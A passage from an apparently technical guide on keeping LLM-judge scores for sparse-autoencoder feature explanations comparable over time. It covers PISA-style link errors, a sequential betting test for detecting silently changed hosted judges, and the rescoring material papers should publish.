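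The link error for any quantity other than a mean needs its own calculation. For the share of students above a threshold, the OECD draws 500 random errors, adds each one to every student's score, and measures how much the share varies. In the invented example, about 14% of features score above 0.85 on the old scale, and a link error of 0.0083 moves that share by about 1.8 percentage points. For a trend over several rounds, PISA also allows for correlation between the link errors. In a chain of judges this correlation can be strong, because the fourth and fifth judges' conversions both contain any mistake in the link between the first and second.

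A group should say how it calculated its link error, because different methods measure different things. The 0.0037 in the invented example reflects only the choice of anchor features. Since 2015, PISA has instead applied the new scaling to the old data, compared the resulting country means with the published ones, and used the spread of the differences as its link error. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, conclude that this method captures other kinds of uncertainty than the one PISA used until 2012, and is not a generalisation of it.

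The closest equivalent for judges is to score several SAEs with both judges and see how much the shift varies. Jin and colleagues scored SAEs from five training methods with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and the standard deviation of the shifts was about 0.003. That figure includes differences between kinds of SAE, which an error calculated from one SAE's features leaves out. However, five SAEs are too few for a reliable estimate.

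### Detecting a hosted judge that changes without notice

All of this assumes the group knows when its judge changed. If a provider updates a hosted model without announcing it, the series will contain scores from a new judge that nobody has linked to the old one.

The usual precaution is to rescore some fixed material on a schedule. *LLM Judges as Raters* had every judge rescore 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end, and estimated that 20 essays would reveal four of its five version changes. But frequent checks produce false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 independent checks.

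*Who Drifted* solves this with a test that stays valid however often someone looks at it. The setting is a company that uses a strong judge to monitor its chatbot. When scores fall, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has changed. The method needs an anchor set of answers with fixed human ratings. After every few ordinary items, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. With the judge's score $y$ and the human rating $h$ both between 0 and 1, the method records

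$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

and compares it with $q_0$, the average of $g$ over all the anchors under the original judge.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(q_0-g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results and small enough that the stake can't go below zero. A second series, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100. With five rated qualities and two directions there are ten series of bets, so raising an alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%, with no limit on how long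 the monitoring lasts.

A separate test of the same type watches for a fall in the chatbot's own scores. A rule then combines the two, using a waiting period of, for example, 300 items:

- If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within 300 items of the chatbot test, the judge has changed.
- If only the chatbot test raises an alarm and the anchor test is still quiet 300 items later, the chatbot has got worse.
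- If neither raises an alarm, nothing has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, and the chatbot test may react first.

The experiments used simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change in the judging after the first 300. The items were chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which moved average scores by at most 0.072. In another, the judge stayed the same but got a stricter prompt. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items.

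| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| False alarms from a repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The common practice is to run a z-test after each new observation, comparing recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level. On HelpSteer2, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms for the new model came before the change. By the same standard, the betting test detected the new model in 58 of 60 streams, apparently because two of its alarms were also premature.

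The new model was more lenient overall, and the chatbot test looks only for falls, so this change was very unlikely to make the rule blame the chatbot. The stricter prompt tests the rule better. On HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly blamed the chatbot in 29 of 120 streams with a waiting period of 50 items, 18 with 150 and 10 with 300. (For TL;DR, the text gives 240 correct out of 240, but the table covers 120 streams.) In half of these streams the chatbot had also got worse, but the rule is designed to report only the judge change. A group that gets this result has to link the judge again before it can draw conclusions about the chatbot.

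Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method detected the new model in only 4 of 60 streams on either dataset, so when checks are sparse, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the judge hasn't changed. The method also pools all topics, which makes it slow to detect a change confined to one topic, such as computer code.

### Using true activations in place of human ratings

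Detection scores could use the same test, with the features' true activations as the fixed labels. Nobody appears to have tried this, so what follows is a proposal.

Human ratings matter less to the method than they seem to. The rating $h$ is the same before and after a change, so a shift in the average of $g$ is half the shift in the judge's average score. The ratings reduce noise, but the original judge's stored scores could do that as well. True activations add information about the kind of change, because they separate activating passages from non-activating ones. Unlike human ratings, they also don't become outdated when people's standards change, provided the group keeps the SAE and the model it was trained on.

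Suppose the old judge in the invented example starts answering yes more often, so that its hit rate rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and its false-alarm rate from 0.22 to 0.30. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.74, so monitoring average scores would not detect the change. The group should therefore bet on the two rates separately. Betting on each rate in both directions requires four bets, and raising an alarm when any stake reaches 40 keeps the overall risk of a mistaken alarm at 10%. For the false-alarm rate, the best bet multiplies the stake by 1.36 for each wrong yes and by 0.90 for each correct no. It would take about 210 non-activating passages on average to reach 40, and somewhat more in practice because nobody knows the best bet in advance.

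A live judge may answer differently when rerun, so one set of stored baseline scores only approximates the judge's true average. *Who Drifted* treats the baseline as exact because the original scores are on file, but a test that runs indefinitely will eventually detect the difference. Averaging several runs over the full anchor set makes this error small.

Research groups also score SAEs in batches rather than in a continuous stream. They could rescore some anchors before and after each SAE and carry the stake over from one SAE to the next. If an alarm went off, the group would rescore every SAE scored since the last check that clearly showed no change, because the judge could have changed well before the alarm. If a new SAE scored badly, the group could rescore more anchors before blaming the SAE, which would serve the same purpose as the waiting period.

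### What a paper should publish

Other researchers can link their own judge to a published series only if the paper includes enough material to rescore the explanations. A group should store most of this material for its own use anyway: the judge's version and settings, the prompt, the explanations, the passages with their activations, and the judge's raw answers. For a hosted judge, the paper should give the dates of the first and last calls, since the model may have changed between them.

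If the passages are under copyright, publishing identifiers and a script that rebuilds the text is a good substitute. *LLM Judges as Raters* did this for essays it couldn't redistribute, and its script verifies the source file with a checksum. Publishing raw answers lets others rescore past results when the scoring rules change. When PISA stopped counting unreached questions as wrong in 2015, it compromised by leaving its past results unchanged and including the uncertainty in the link error.

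The paper should also include:

- **Each judge's score for every anchor feature**, including the scores for shuffled explanations. Means and correlations are not enough to fit a conversion or to check it for different kinds of feature.
- **The conversion**, with its coefficients, the range of scores behind it and the kinds of feature in the anchor set.
- **The link error**, with the method used to calculate it and the number of links back to the first judge.

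The paper should also report the unconverted scores, so that a later group with a better conversion can apply it to them. In the invented example, the entry for the newer SAE would list 0.82 with the new judge and 0.765 in the old judge's units, from a linear conversion with a link error of 0.004.
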